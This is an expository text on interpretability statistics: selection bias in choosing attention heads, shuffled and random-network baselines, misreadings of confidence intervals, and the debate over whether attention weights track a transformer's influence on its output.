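Papers often search all heads and report the one with the highest mean. Some of that head's lead is usually luck. If all 144 heads had the same true mean and independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate would on average be about 2.6 standard errors above that mean. With a true mean of 0.050 and a standard error of 0.004, a researcher would typically report about 0.060 ± 0.008. The usual 95% interval for the selected head would contain the true mean in fewer than 3% of studies.

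The bias is small when one head's mean is far above the rest. If one head has a mean of 0.60 and all the others are near 0.05, the search will select that head almost regardless of noise. The bias is more serious for small effects, such as a change of 0.01 after rewording the instruction.

The simplest solution is to choose the head on one set of prompts and estimate its mean on another. With 200 prompts split in half, the standard error rises from 0.0040 to 0.0057, but the ordinary t-interval is valid again. The split has to keep clusters together. If tokens from one prompt appear in both halves, some of the selection bias remains in the estimate.

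Xue and colleagues divided their conversations into two halves and ranked the heads in each half by their attention to the letters. They kept the smallest set of heads that accounted for at least 90% of this attention and measured the set's attention in the other half. In the experiment with ten games, this selected 15 heads in each Qwen model and 17 in each Gemma model. To compare direct answers with answers after reasoning, they selected the heads using only the trials with reasoning. Splitting the data keeps heads that ranked high by chance from inflating the result, but the selected heads may still not be the ones that attend most to the letters in direct answers.

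### Uniform and shuffled baselines

Even a precisely measured mean needs a baseline. The simplest is uniform attention, but almost any trained head departs from it, so exceeding it is weak evidence that a head is specialised.

*BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020) used two baselines for a protein transformer that also has 144 heads and whose tokens are amino acids. For each of the 20 standard amino acids, the researchers found the head that directed the largest proportion of its strong attention weights (those above 0.3) to that amino acid. They first compared this proportion with the amino acid's frequency in the data. All 20 results were significant at p < 0.00001 after a Bonferroni correction for the number of heads.

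They then shuffled the attention weights from each token at random and repeated the search. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights but breaks their connection to particular amino acids. The best shuffled head still exceeded the background frequency for all 20. For glutamine, it even beat the trained model:

| Amino acid | Background | Best trained head | Best shuffled head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proline | 4.6% | 98.3% | 7.6% |
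| Glutamic acid | 6.9% | 16.2% | 11.8% |
| Glutamine | 3.8% | 7.1% | 9.2% |

Choosing the best of 144 heads probably explains part of this. Vig and colleagues included heads with as few as 100 strong weights. If every head had only 100, the best would reach almost 9% for glutamine by chance. Their significance test also treats every strong weight as an independent observation, although many come from the same protein, so the p-values are likely too small. The shuffled baseline is the more informative comparison because it went through the same search as the real data. The result for proline is convincing under either baseline, but the one for glutamine is not.

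Researchers can also shuffle the words in each prompt and run the model again. This keeps the length and vocabulary but destroys the sentence structure. A head that always attends to the previous token will score about the same on shuffled text. That counts against the idea that the head responds to grammar, but it doesn't make its attention to the previous token an artefact.

### Randomised networks

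Researchers can also run the same analysis on a computational null, a system known to lack the claimed mechanism, often a network with the same architecture but random weights. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue for routinely testing interpretability findings this way. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people. A standard analysis of its brain scans found apparent responses because it didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

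Their demonstration uses a BERT model with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged each sentence's token vectors. For each layer, they calculated how strongly the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05. A simple classifier trained on the vectors, called a probe, also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

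Méloux and colleagues deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they write in their revised text that the correlations would not be expected to survive correction. The probe's success is harder to dismiss. Random layers scramble the vectors but preserve much of the information about which words a sentence contains, and words such as "terrible" indicate the sentiment. A probe can therefore find information in an untrained network.

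An appendix turns this comparison into a test. The researcher calculates a statistic T, such as the probe's accuracy, for the trained model and for B randomised copies. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised copies with } T \ge T_{\text{trained}}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 100 randomised copies match or beat the trained model, p is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. Adding 1 to both counts keeps p above zero and makes the test valid for any number of copies. With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

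Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 randomised copies each:

- **Sentiment.** With 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat random guessing. None was statistically distinguishable from probes on the randomised copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers of BERT remained significantly better than the randomised copies, by a much smaller margin than over the simpler baseline.
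- **Locations of places.** In Pythia-160M, the initial word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Random layers on top of them reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers improved on the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant in the final layers.

A layer that fails the test may still contain information about sentiment. Failing only means that the probe's accuracy is not unusual for a random network, so that accuracy isn't evidence that training put the information there.

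The same test works for mean attention, but it needs at least 2,879 randomised copies for a single head to pass a Bonferroni correction for 144 heads, because fewer can't produce a small enough p-value. It is better to compare the highest mean among all heads in the trained model with the highest mean in each copy. This accounts for the search over heads, and 20 copies are enough to reach p < 0.05.

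Random weights may still be too easy a baseline for attention. When Vig and colleagues tried a randomly initialised protein model, it produced no attention weights above 0.3 on any sequence. If random networks spread attention almost evenly, beating one shows little more than beating the uniform baseline. Méloux and colleagues list stricter alternatives, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a partly trained copy of the model. A partly trained copy can show whether an attention pattern appeared before or after the model learned the behaviour the pattern is supposed to explain.

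### Resampling the pixels of an image

In *Regularizing Attention Scores with Bootstrapping*, Chung and Laletin (2026) build a null distribution from the input to remove background noise from the attention maps of vision transformers. These models divide an image into small patches and treat each patch as a token. The maps show how much attention each patch receives from a special token that summarises the image, averaged over all heads in the last layer.

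Their bootstrap resamples the pixels within a single image, either by drawing pixels from the original with replacement or by generating new ones from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation in each colour channel. This produces a noise image with roughly the original's colours. The model's attention to the patches of the noise image serves as the null distribution, and each original patch's p-value is based on how many null values exceed its attention.

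The method sets a patch's attention to zero if that attention is below the null average or its p-value is above a threshold. In the main evaluation the threshold was 0.3, which Chung and Laletin describe as rather arbitrary. A patch can therefore count as significant even if almost 30% of the patches in pure noise receive more attention. Chung and Laletin also offer thresholds based on an estimated false discovery rate, and one that the method sets automatically.

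The method was tested on photographs with a square of random noise pasted in. In one example, thresholding lowered the average percentile rank of the square's patches in the attention map from the 16th to about the 2nd. Across 1,286 images, it reduced the average percentile to 6–8% of its original value, depending on the version.

This evaluation favours the method in two ways. The pasted noise has the same distribution as the noise image that defines the null, and the main results exclude images where the model's attention to the square was far from the null average. Suppression was still quite good on average when Chung and Laletin included those images. It was a few times weaker when they scattered the noise in small clusters, because some clusters lay on objects the model attended to, so those clusters received high attention too.

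The p-values also depend on settings such as the number of noise images. Using more noise images weakened the suppression, whereas in an ordinary test more draws from the null only make the p-value more stable. Most of the experiments used a single noise image.

The method doesn't provide a confidence interval for mean attention because it doesn't resample the images. It also doesn't test causation. Chung and Laletin didn't check whether the patches that kept their attention affected the model's output, for instance by covering them and running the model again. On lung scans, they measured how much sparser the attention maps became, but not whether the remaining attention fell on tumours.

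## What a narrow interval says and how readers misread it

A narrow 95% interval for mean attention shows that a researcher has estimated one average precisely, but only for the population that the sampling units came from and only if the assumptions behind the calculation hold. For head 5.1, the interval 0.30 ± 0.01 estimates the head's average attention to the previous token over prompts like the 400 in the sample. Attention could still vary widely from prompt to prompt, the average could change in other conditions, and the usual explanation of the average could be wrong.

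### What precision leaves open

The interval from 0.29 to 0.31 describes individual prompts poorly. If the prompt means follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10, only about 8% of prompts have a mean inside the interval, while 95% have one between 0.10 and 0.50. With 40,000 prompts, the interval would shrink to ±0.001 and contain the means of fewer than 1% of prompts, even though the head's behavior would be the same.

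A precisely measured effect can also be tiny. Suppose rewording an instruction raises a head's attention to it by 0.002 on average, and the difference in attention between the two versions of a prompt has a standard deviation of 0.025. With 10,000 prompts, the interval for the mean difference is 0.0020 ± 0.0005, which clearly excludes zero. But if the differences are normally distributed, the rewording raises attention on only about 53% of prompts and lowers it on the rest.

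A narrow interval estimates mean attention only under the conditions tested, and the mean may differ under new ones. In Rivière and Trott's study, for example, inserting phrases reduced a Pythia-14M head's attention to the disambiguating word.

A narrow interval also doesn't establish what the average means. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, treat explanations of a model as statistics, which reduce a complicated function to something simpler, such as a single number. In their terms, a statistic has an interpretation only if it formalises an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear. They argue that many methods for ranking input features by importance fail this test. The methods give very different rankings, so they can't all formalise the same concept of importance.

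Mean attention has the same problem when researchers use it to measure importance. In the earlier example of a short instruction and a long document, the document received more total attention, but the instruction received more per token. These two rankings would still conflict even if a study estimated both averages to three decimal places.

A narrow interval does not always indicate a precise estimate, a point Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016) raise in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*. For the head that attends to a negation on only 5% of prompts, for example, the t-interval is narrowest in the samples where it misses the true mean.

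### Why more data doesn't fix a mismatch

Collecting more prompts reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't close a gap between the average a researcher measures and the quantity they want to know. In the earlier example, a head gives the previous token 0.90 of its attention from position 2 and 0.30 from every later position. A researcher who wants the figure for later positions but forgets to exclude position 2 will measure 0.32 on texts of 31 tokens, which is 0.02 too high however many texts they use.

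If the measured values have a standard deviation s and the gap is δ, the probability that a 95% interval contains the quantity of interest is approximately

$$\Phi\left(1.96 - \frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{s}\right) - \Phi\left(-1.96 - \frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{s}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With a gap of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the results are:

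| Prompts | Half-width of the interval | Contains the average measured | Contains the quantity of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.039 | 95% | 83% |
| 100 | 0.020 | 95% | 48% |
| 400 | 0.010 | 95% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 95% | almost never |

With 25 prompts, the gap between the two values equals one standard error, and the interval usually includes both. With 10,000 prompts, the gap is 20 standard errors.

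The estimate itself improves as the sample grows. Its typical (root-mean-square) distance from the quantity of interest falls from 0.028 with 25 prompts to 0.020 with 10,000. But almost all of the remaining error comes from the gap, which the interval doesn't account for.

A very narrow interval is therefore reliable only if the measured quantity is very close to the one in the claim. With 10,000 prompts, a gap of only 0.001 reduces coverage to 83%, and decisions about early positions or the mixture of texts can easily shift a mean by 0.02. If a researcher can argue that the gap is at most 0.02 in either direction, adding 0.02 to each side of the interval restores coverage to at least 95%. This increases the half-width for 10,000 prompts from 0.002 to 0.022.

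### How readers interpret intervals

Even people who use confidence intervals in their work often get the definition wrong. Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, surveyed 120 researchers, 34 master's students and 442 first-year students, all in psychology. The questionnaire described a professor who reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean. Participants marked six statements as true or false, with "false" defined as not following logically from the result, and all six were false.

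The researchers endorsed 3.45 of the statements on average. The first-year students, who had not yet taken a course in statistical inference, endorsed 3.51. Only 3% of researchers rejected all six, and their self-rated experience with statistics was almost unrelated to the number of mistakes. Three of the statements show what participants got wrong:

| Statement | Researchers who endorsed it |
|---|---|
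| The hypothesis that the true mean is 0 is likely to be incorrect | 86% |
| The true mean has a 95% chance of being inside the professor's interval | 59% |
| In repeated experiments, the true mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 in 95% of cases | 58% |

In the standard theory, the 95% is the share of repeated experiments in which the interval would contain the true mean. The true mean is fixed, and only the interval changes from one experiment to the next.

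The psychologists Jeff Miller and Rolf Ulrich objected that participants may have understood the statements in a different sense, in which they could be correct. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues defended the original conclusion in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2015). Another weakness of the survey is that all six statements are false, so the total endorsed can't separate misunderstanding from a habit of answering "true". Someone who guessed at random would endorse three on average. One of the statements, that we can be 95% confident that the professor's interval contains the true mean, is also close to the wording in many textbooks.

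For mean attention, this misunderstanding may do little practical harm. Hoekstra and colleagues reject treating a confidence interval as interchangeable with a Bayesian interval, which does assign a probability to the true mean, but they acknowledge that the two can coincide numerically. Mistaking the precision of a mean for the spread of the data matters more, because in the 400-prompt example the range that contains 95% of prompts is twenty times as wide as the confidence interval.

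In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) tested whether the choice of error bars causes this mistake. In their first experiment, 2,351 online participants imagined competing against an equally skilled opponent to slide a boulder farther across ice. The winner would receive 250 "Ice Dollars", and participants could rent a special boulder. The standard boulder slid 100 metres on average and the special one 104, both with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would beat the standard one 57% of the time.

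Some participants saw the two means with 95% confidence intervals, calculated from 1,000 slides of each boulder. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which show where most individual slides end. The confidence intervals extended about 1 metre on either side of each mean, and the prediction intervals about 30 metres.

The researchers analysed the answers of the 1,743 participants who passed an attention check. When the caption matched the plot, the averages were:

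| | Confidence intervals | Prediction intervals | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of winning | 86% | 67% | 57% |
| Price offered, in Ice Dollars | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |

The correct price assumes that a participant only wants to maximise expected winnings. Adding information about the other kind of interval to the caption brought the average offers closer together, to 72 and 54, but they still clearly differed.

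In a second experiment, participants also showed where they expected 100 slides of each boulder to end. With the original boulders, the average standard deviation of these distributions was about 11 metres among participants who had seen confidence intervals and about 17.5 metres among those who had seen prediction intervals. The true value was 15.3 metres. Participants who saw confidence intervals also responded less to the size of the effect. When Hofman and colleagues made the special boulder good enough to win 76% of the time, the average estimate of its chance of winning rose by 3 percentage points with confidence intervals and 10 with prediction intervals. Many estimates in the confidence-interval group were already close to 100%, which left little room for an increase.

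Stretching the vertical axis of the confidence interval plot to match the other plot reduced the errors only somewhat. This matters for mean attention because a plot whose axis runs from 0.28 to 0.32 can make a difference of 0.01 look large. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested eight chart designs in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*. They warn that when a design emphasises means, readers may overlook the uncertainty and judge an effect by the visual distance between the means.

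Professional training doesn't prevent the error. Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023), in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, ran three randomised experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Participants saw the same findings with the uncertainty of the estimate, the variability of individual outcomes, or both. Showing only the uncertainty of the estimate led them to overestimate treatment effects. Showing both made their judgements more accurate and, on average, didn't change their other impressions of the results.

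In *Confusions about inference, prediction, and probability of superiority*, Eckles (2023) accepts this central finding but criticises one of the measures. The probability of superiority is the chance that a random outcome from one group exceeds a random outcome from another. This is the chance of winning in the boulder game, but it need not equal the share of cases that a treatment improves. Suppose a new wording changes the attention an instruction receives from 0.50 to 0.05 on one prompt, from 0.10 to 0.20 on a second and from 0.30 to 0.40 on a third. Attention rises on two of the three prompts, but a randomly chosen value under the new wording exceeds a randomly chosen value under the old one only a third of the time.

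Interpretability researchers can run the same prompt with both wordings, so they can plot the individual differences and count how many are positive. Medical researchers usually can't do this, because they would have to observe the same patient both with and without a treatment.

Charts that hide variability may also affect which explanations readers accept. *Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022) reports experiments in which people saw charts of social outcomes that showed differences between groups either as dots for the averages or with prediction intervals. Those who saw only the dots agreed more strongly with explanations that attributed the differences to the people in those groups, although neither chart contained evidence about causes.

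None of these studies tested plots of attention weights or recruited interpretability researchers as a group. Similar misreadings are likely, because the standard error shrinks with sample size for attention just as it does for sliding boulders, but nobody knows how large the misreadings would be. The tasks in the boulder experiments also depended on individual outcomes. For a claim only about the average over many prompts, the confidence interval is the appropriate range.

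### Four ways an attention result can fail

A reader can understand the interval correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four problems that researchers often group as fragility: estimation error, misspecification, non-identifiability, and a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. Suppose a paper reports that head 5.1 gives 0.30 ± 0.01 of its attention to the previous token, and concludes that the head helps the model continue repeated sequences by carrying information from each token to the next. All four problems could affect this conclusion.

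Estimation error includes error from variation across prompts, datasets, training seeds and analysis settings, and from failing to correct for multiple tests. The interval for head 5.1 covers only the variation between prompts. It is too narrow if the researchers picked the head because it had the highest mean of the 144 heads, or if the claim extends to newly trained copies of the model.

A narrow interval also leaves out the effect of choices made during the analysis. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* (2021) describes how researchers can reach different results from the same data by choosing different preprocessing, models, parameters and methods. Reporting only the most favourable result can lead to substantial overestimates. Choosing whether to include position 2, whether to weight texts or positions equally, and whether to rescale the weights after removing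 the sink gives eight possible means, each of which can have a narrow interval.

**Misspecification** means that even the best explanation of the kind being considered fits poorly. Suppose head 5.1 gives the previous token 0.80 of its attention when the current and previous tokens belong to the same word, which happens at a third of positions, and 0.05 everywhere else. The mean is 0.30. If a researcher considers only explanations in which the head always gives the previous token the same share, the best-fitting share is 0.30, but it is typically wrong by about 0.35 at any one position. More prompts would make the estimate of the mean more precise but would not reduce that error. An explanation that distinguishes the two kinds of position would remove it. Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the error that remains after choosing the best explanation.

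**Non-identifiability** means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. In the "The cat sat" example, the head gave "cat" a weight of 0.67, and its value vector was (0, 1), so "cat" contributed 0.67 to the head's mixture. With a value vector of (0, 10), it would contribute 6.7. Both versions of the head have identical attention weights, so we couldn't distinguish them by attention alone, however many prompts we measured.

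Méloux and colleagues write that better estimates of uncertainty do not by themselves solve this problem. Researchers can rule out some explanations in advance or collect a different kind of evidence, for example by intervening on the model. Interventions also have an identifiability problem when several pathways can each produce a behaviour, because removing one may change little. Preferring simple explanations helps only sometimes, because several incompatible circuits can be equally small and reproduce the model's behaviour equally well. In such cases, Méloux and colleagues advise reporting all the explanations that fit instead of choosing one.

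**A mismatch between quantity and claim** arises when a study measures one thing and draws a conclusion about another. For example, a study might show that a simple classifier can read a concept from a network's internal values, then present this as evidence that the network computes the concept. The randomised BERT demonstration had both this problem and estimation error. For head 5.1, the study measured where the head attends but drew a conclusion about what it contributes to the output, which its attention may not show.

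This mismatch is more serious than the gap of 0.02 in the coverage calculation. Both quantities in that calculation were mean attention weights, so the researcher could have widened the interval. The head's effect on the output, however, might be a change in the probability of the next token. An interval of 0.29 to 0.31 for attention gives no range for that change, and widening it would not help.

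There is no mismatch if the paper claims only that the head gives the previous token 0.30 of its attention on average over a stated population of prompts. Bordt and colleagues defend the view that explanations are descriptive statistics. Méloux and colleagues consider that view compatible with their own framework for claims of this kind. They add that many interpretability claims are about what a component does, and that evaluating those claims requires evidence about interventions.

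## Whether attention weights track influence on the output

A token influences a model's output if removing or altering it changes the prediction. Since 2019, researchers have tested whether the tokens with the largest attention weights are also the most influential. The results vary by model and head, and depend partly on how researchers define an explanation.

### The 2019 experiments

The dispute began with text classifiers simpler than today's language models. Most used a recurrent network that processed the text word by word in both directions, so the vector for each word also carried information about the surrounding words. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of these vectors, with one set of weights per text, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction.

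Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained attention-based models to classify reviews, news and medical records, to answer questions, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They required an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it gives the actual reason for a prediction. If attention weights were faithful, they expected the weights to agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights to produce different predictions.

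To test the first property, they ranked the words of each text by attention and compared this ranking with two others. One used gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input, and the other used the change in the output after removing the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives average values, with a range where the two classes differ:

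| Task | Gradients, recurrent model | Word removal, recurrent model | Gradients, model without context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in medical records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A τ of 0.37 means that two rankings put just under 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation with gradients was statistically significant for at least 99% of the film reviews but for under 60% of the texts in another sentiment dataset, even though the average τ was about the same. The reviews are longer, averaging 179 words against 19, so the same weak agreement is more likely to be statistically significant.

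To test the second property, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, the model gave much of its attention to the word "waste", but shuffling the weights at random typically changed the predicted probability by only 0.006. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between the weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed 0.69, and for many texts it came close to that maximum. The main exception was medical records that the model classified as showing diabetes, where a few words were decisive and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

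Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or word removal as the true measure of importance, and they acknowledge that many irrelevant words could artificially lower τ. They doubt that this noise explains the whole result, because gradients and word removal generally agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test. They asked only whether attention correctly ranks the vectors entering the attention layer by their influence on the output, regardless of which words those vectors represent. Their models sorted texts into five or ten classes. To test the ranking, they set selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and reran the final layer.

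They first removed either the vector with the largest weight or one chosen at random. In models that attend to whole sentences, removing the top vector changed the predicted class in 8–12% of texts where removing the random one did not, and neither removal changed it in 84–90%. Removing the top vector usually had at least as much effect as removing a random one, but the difference was often very small, even when their weights differed by 0.4.

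Serrano and Smith then removed vectors in ranked order until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In every model whose vectors included context, the number of texts where ranking by gradients needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number where ranking by attention did. In models without context, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance, but note that their results cover only text classification and may not extend to attention with many heads.

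### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but dispute what the altered weights show. A trained model calculates its attention weights using parameters it learned jointly with all its others. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any single model would produce those replacements. A film review has about 179 weights and a single output probability, so many combinations of weights will give the same output. Finding a second possible explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

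Their own tests begin with a baseline that gives every word the same weight. On news articles, the baseline lowered the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960. If a model barely needs attention, harmless changes to the attention weights are weak evidence about attention in general. On the diabetes records, the baseline lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention contributed more there.

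They also retrained the models with eight different seeds to see how much attention varies without deliberate manipulation. The weights were surprisingly stable on short film reviews, but differed widely between seeds on the medical records of patients without diabetes. This makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found for those records less striking.

The most demanding test was to train a complete second model, an adversary, to give the same predictions as the original with different attention. For each text, it minimised

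$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the distance between the two models' predictions, the second is the divergence between their attention weights, and λ sets how strongly training favours attention that differs from the original's. On IMDB reviews, one adversary reached an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.41 from the original model's attention and an F1 of 0.906, compared with the original's 0.902. With a larger λ, the divergence rose to 0.62 and F1 was still 0.905. The objection that no single model would produce the altered weights therefore doesn't hold for this dataset.

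Wiegreffe and Pinter then checked whether the alternative weights were equally informative. They trained a simple network that sees each word without its context and forced it to use weights from different sources. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
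| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were more useful than the adversary's on three of the four tasks, so trained attention gives weight to words that carry information about the answer. This is evidence that the words are useful to another network, but it doesn't show that the original model relied on them, which a faithful explanation requires.

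Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, which only have to make sense to a person. They argue that alternative attention weights don't invalidate plausible explanations, but they agree that adversarial weights are a reason for caution for anyone who wants the one faithful account of a prediction.

Later results suggest that how closely attention weights track influence on the output depends on the task and the training. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversarial training failed to produce different attention for question answering and sentence inference. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) compares ordinary recurrent classifiers with versions trained to keep each vector closer to its own word, for example by also predicting masked words. In one comparison, on the hockey and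 baseball posts, both versions initially scored about 91. Shuffling the attention weights lowered the ordinary model's score by 14 points and the other version's by 66.

### Why weight and influence can differ

In transformers, a token's attention weight may not match its influence on the model's output, because several steps between a head's softmax and the output can change how much the token contributes. One of these steps multiplies the weight by the token's value vector. In the earlier example, "cat" had the largest weight but contributed the least because its value vector was short.

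Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how common this is in BERT. They wrote a head's output at position i as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where f(x) is the value vector after the output matrix. They then used the length of the weighted vector, ‖αf(x)‖, as the measure of a token's contribution. The data were 992 passages from Wikipedia, and the table shows the rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of f(x):

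| Token | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Separator between passages | −0.69 |
| Start token | −0.34 |
| Commas and full stops | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

BERT's heads give the separator token a lot of attention, but the separator adds little to the output because its transformed vectors tend to be shortest where its attention weight is largest. BERT also gives common words shorter vectors, while its attention weights are almost unrelated to word frequency. The mismatch between weight and influence is probably smaller for ordinary tokens, because the standard deviation of the vector lengths is 22% of their mean in an average head, and attention weights usually differ by much more than that. Mean attention is therefore most likely to be misleading when it includes special tokens or punctuation.

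In a German–English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched each English word to the German word with the largest weight or the longest weighted vector. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with vector lengths, averaged over five training seeds. A rough 95% interval for the difference, treating the two sets of results as independent, is 0.3 to 9.3 percentage points. The single head with the highest average vector length had a mean error rate of 35.5%. One seed's error rate of 77.5% raised this mean well above the other four seeds' rates, which were between 23.6% and 25.7%.

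Vector length is also an incomplete measure of influence. Two long vectors can cancel out if they point in opposite directions, and a long vector may point in a direction that has no effect on later layers.

#### Weights that cancel out

A head's attention weights can change without changing its output. Suppose three tokens have the value vectors (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5). Weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 produce the weighted sum (5, 5), and so do weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The third token's weight is four times as large in the second case, but the head's effect on later parts of the model is the same.

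This happens because the third value vector is the average of the other two. In general, some combination of value vectors must cancel out whenever a text has more tokens than a value vector has entries. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) gives the number of independent combinations as the number of tokens minus the rank of the matrix of value vectors. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so a text of 128 tokens has at least 64 such combinations. Attention weights must also sum to 1, which leaves at least 63 independent ways to change them without changing the output. However, the model's queries and keys cannot produce every alternative set of weights.

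*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proposes separating the part of the attention that cancels out from the part that affects the output, called effective attention. If A is the attention matrix and V the matrix of value vectors, then

$$A = A^{\parallel} + A^{\perp}, \qquad A^{\parallel}V = 0, \qquad AV = A^{\perp}V$$

Effective attention is A⊥. In the example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, one third for each token. In other cases the effective weights can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they are no longer shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection that keeps the weights as shares.

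Sun and Marasović compared ordinary and effective attention in BERT models fine-tuned for five language tasks. In the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, vertical stripes made up 28% of ordinary attention patterns and 12% of effective ones. Such stripes usually mean that many positions attend to the same separator or start token. In effective attention, the separator and punctuation mostly lost their prominence, but the start token did not. Kobayashi and colleagues found that both the separator and the start token contributed little, so the two corrections can give different results for the start token.

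#### Mixed information and other pathways

A head that attends to a position may use information from words other than the one at that position, because each transformer layer adds information from other tokens to the vector at every position. By layer 10, the vector at "cat" may contain information about the whole sentence before it.

The 2019 experiments support this explanation. Jain and Wallace found much closer agreement between attention and gradients in models that process each word without context. Serrano and Smith compared recurrent models with models that give each word information only about its near neighbours. The recurrent models kept their original decision after many more removals, which suggests that they had spread the relevant information over many positions.

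The effect of removing a head also depends on whether the model has other routes to the same prediction. Kadem and Zheng describe two heads that perform the same function. Removing either has little effect, but removing both has a large one. So if removing a head with high attention has no effect, the head may do nothing useful, or another head may do the same job.

### Shifting attention in language models

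Dangal and Shakya tested mean attention directly by changing it in text-generating models. They had already measured the steep fall with distance described earlier, and every drop beyond a distance of 10 had a p-value under 10⁻¹³.

The p-values are small because the means are very precise. In GPT-2, ten random seeds gave a mean of 0.01837 at distance 5, with a standard deviation of 0.00017, so a 95% interval would be about ±0.00012. The seeds changed only which texts and positions were sampled from one test set, so the interval describes this model on that set.

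The researchers suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model relay information over longer distances. If so, more attention to these function words might improve predictions. They added a constant δ of up to 2 to the attention score of every function word before the softmax, in every head and layer.

If function words together hold a share s of a row's attention, this changes the weight α of each of them to

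$$\alpha' = \alpha \times \frac{e^{\delta}}{1 + s\,(e^{\delta} - 1)}$$

In "The cat sat", a δ of 2 would raise the weight on "The" from 0.24 to 0.71. Dangal and Shakya measured a much smaller change. At a distance of 5 tokens, mean attention to function words rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

According to the formula, a rise this small requires function words to already hold about 80% of the attention, which is hard to reconcile with a large attention sink on the first token. Later layers may have counteracted some of the bias, or the average may have included other tokens, since the starting value for OPT-1.3B, 0.0113, equals the mean for all tokens at that distance. The measured rise may therefore not reflect how much attention moved.

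The effect on performance was small or inconsistent. The outcome was the change, in percentage points, in a measure of how far performance deteriorates with distance:

| Model | Seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement; best result +0.33 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | About +1.6 at distances 10–30, −0.3 at 40–90; roughly zero overall |
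| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse; largest loss 5.03 |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that mean attention mostly describes what the model does rather than limiting its performance. The GPT-2 result supports this most clearly. The researchers call the harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B preliminary because it rests on two seeds, but the lack of improvement in LLaMA-3.2-1B has the same weakness. With so few seeds, even a large effect could fail to reach significance. In OPT-1.3B, the effects at three distances were individually significant (p-values from 0.003 to 0.019), but none would pass a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests.

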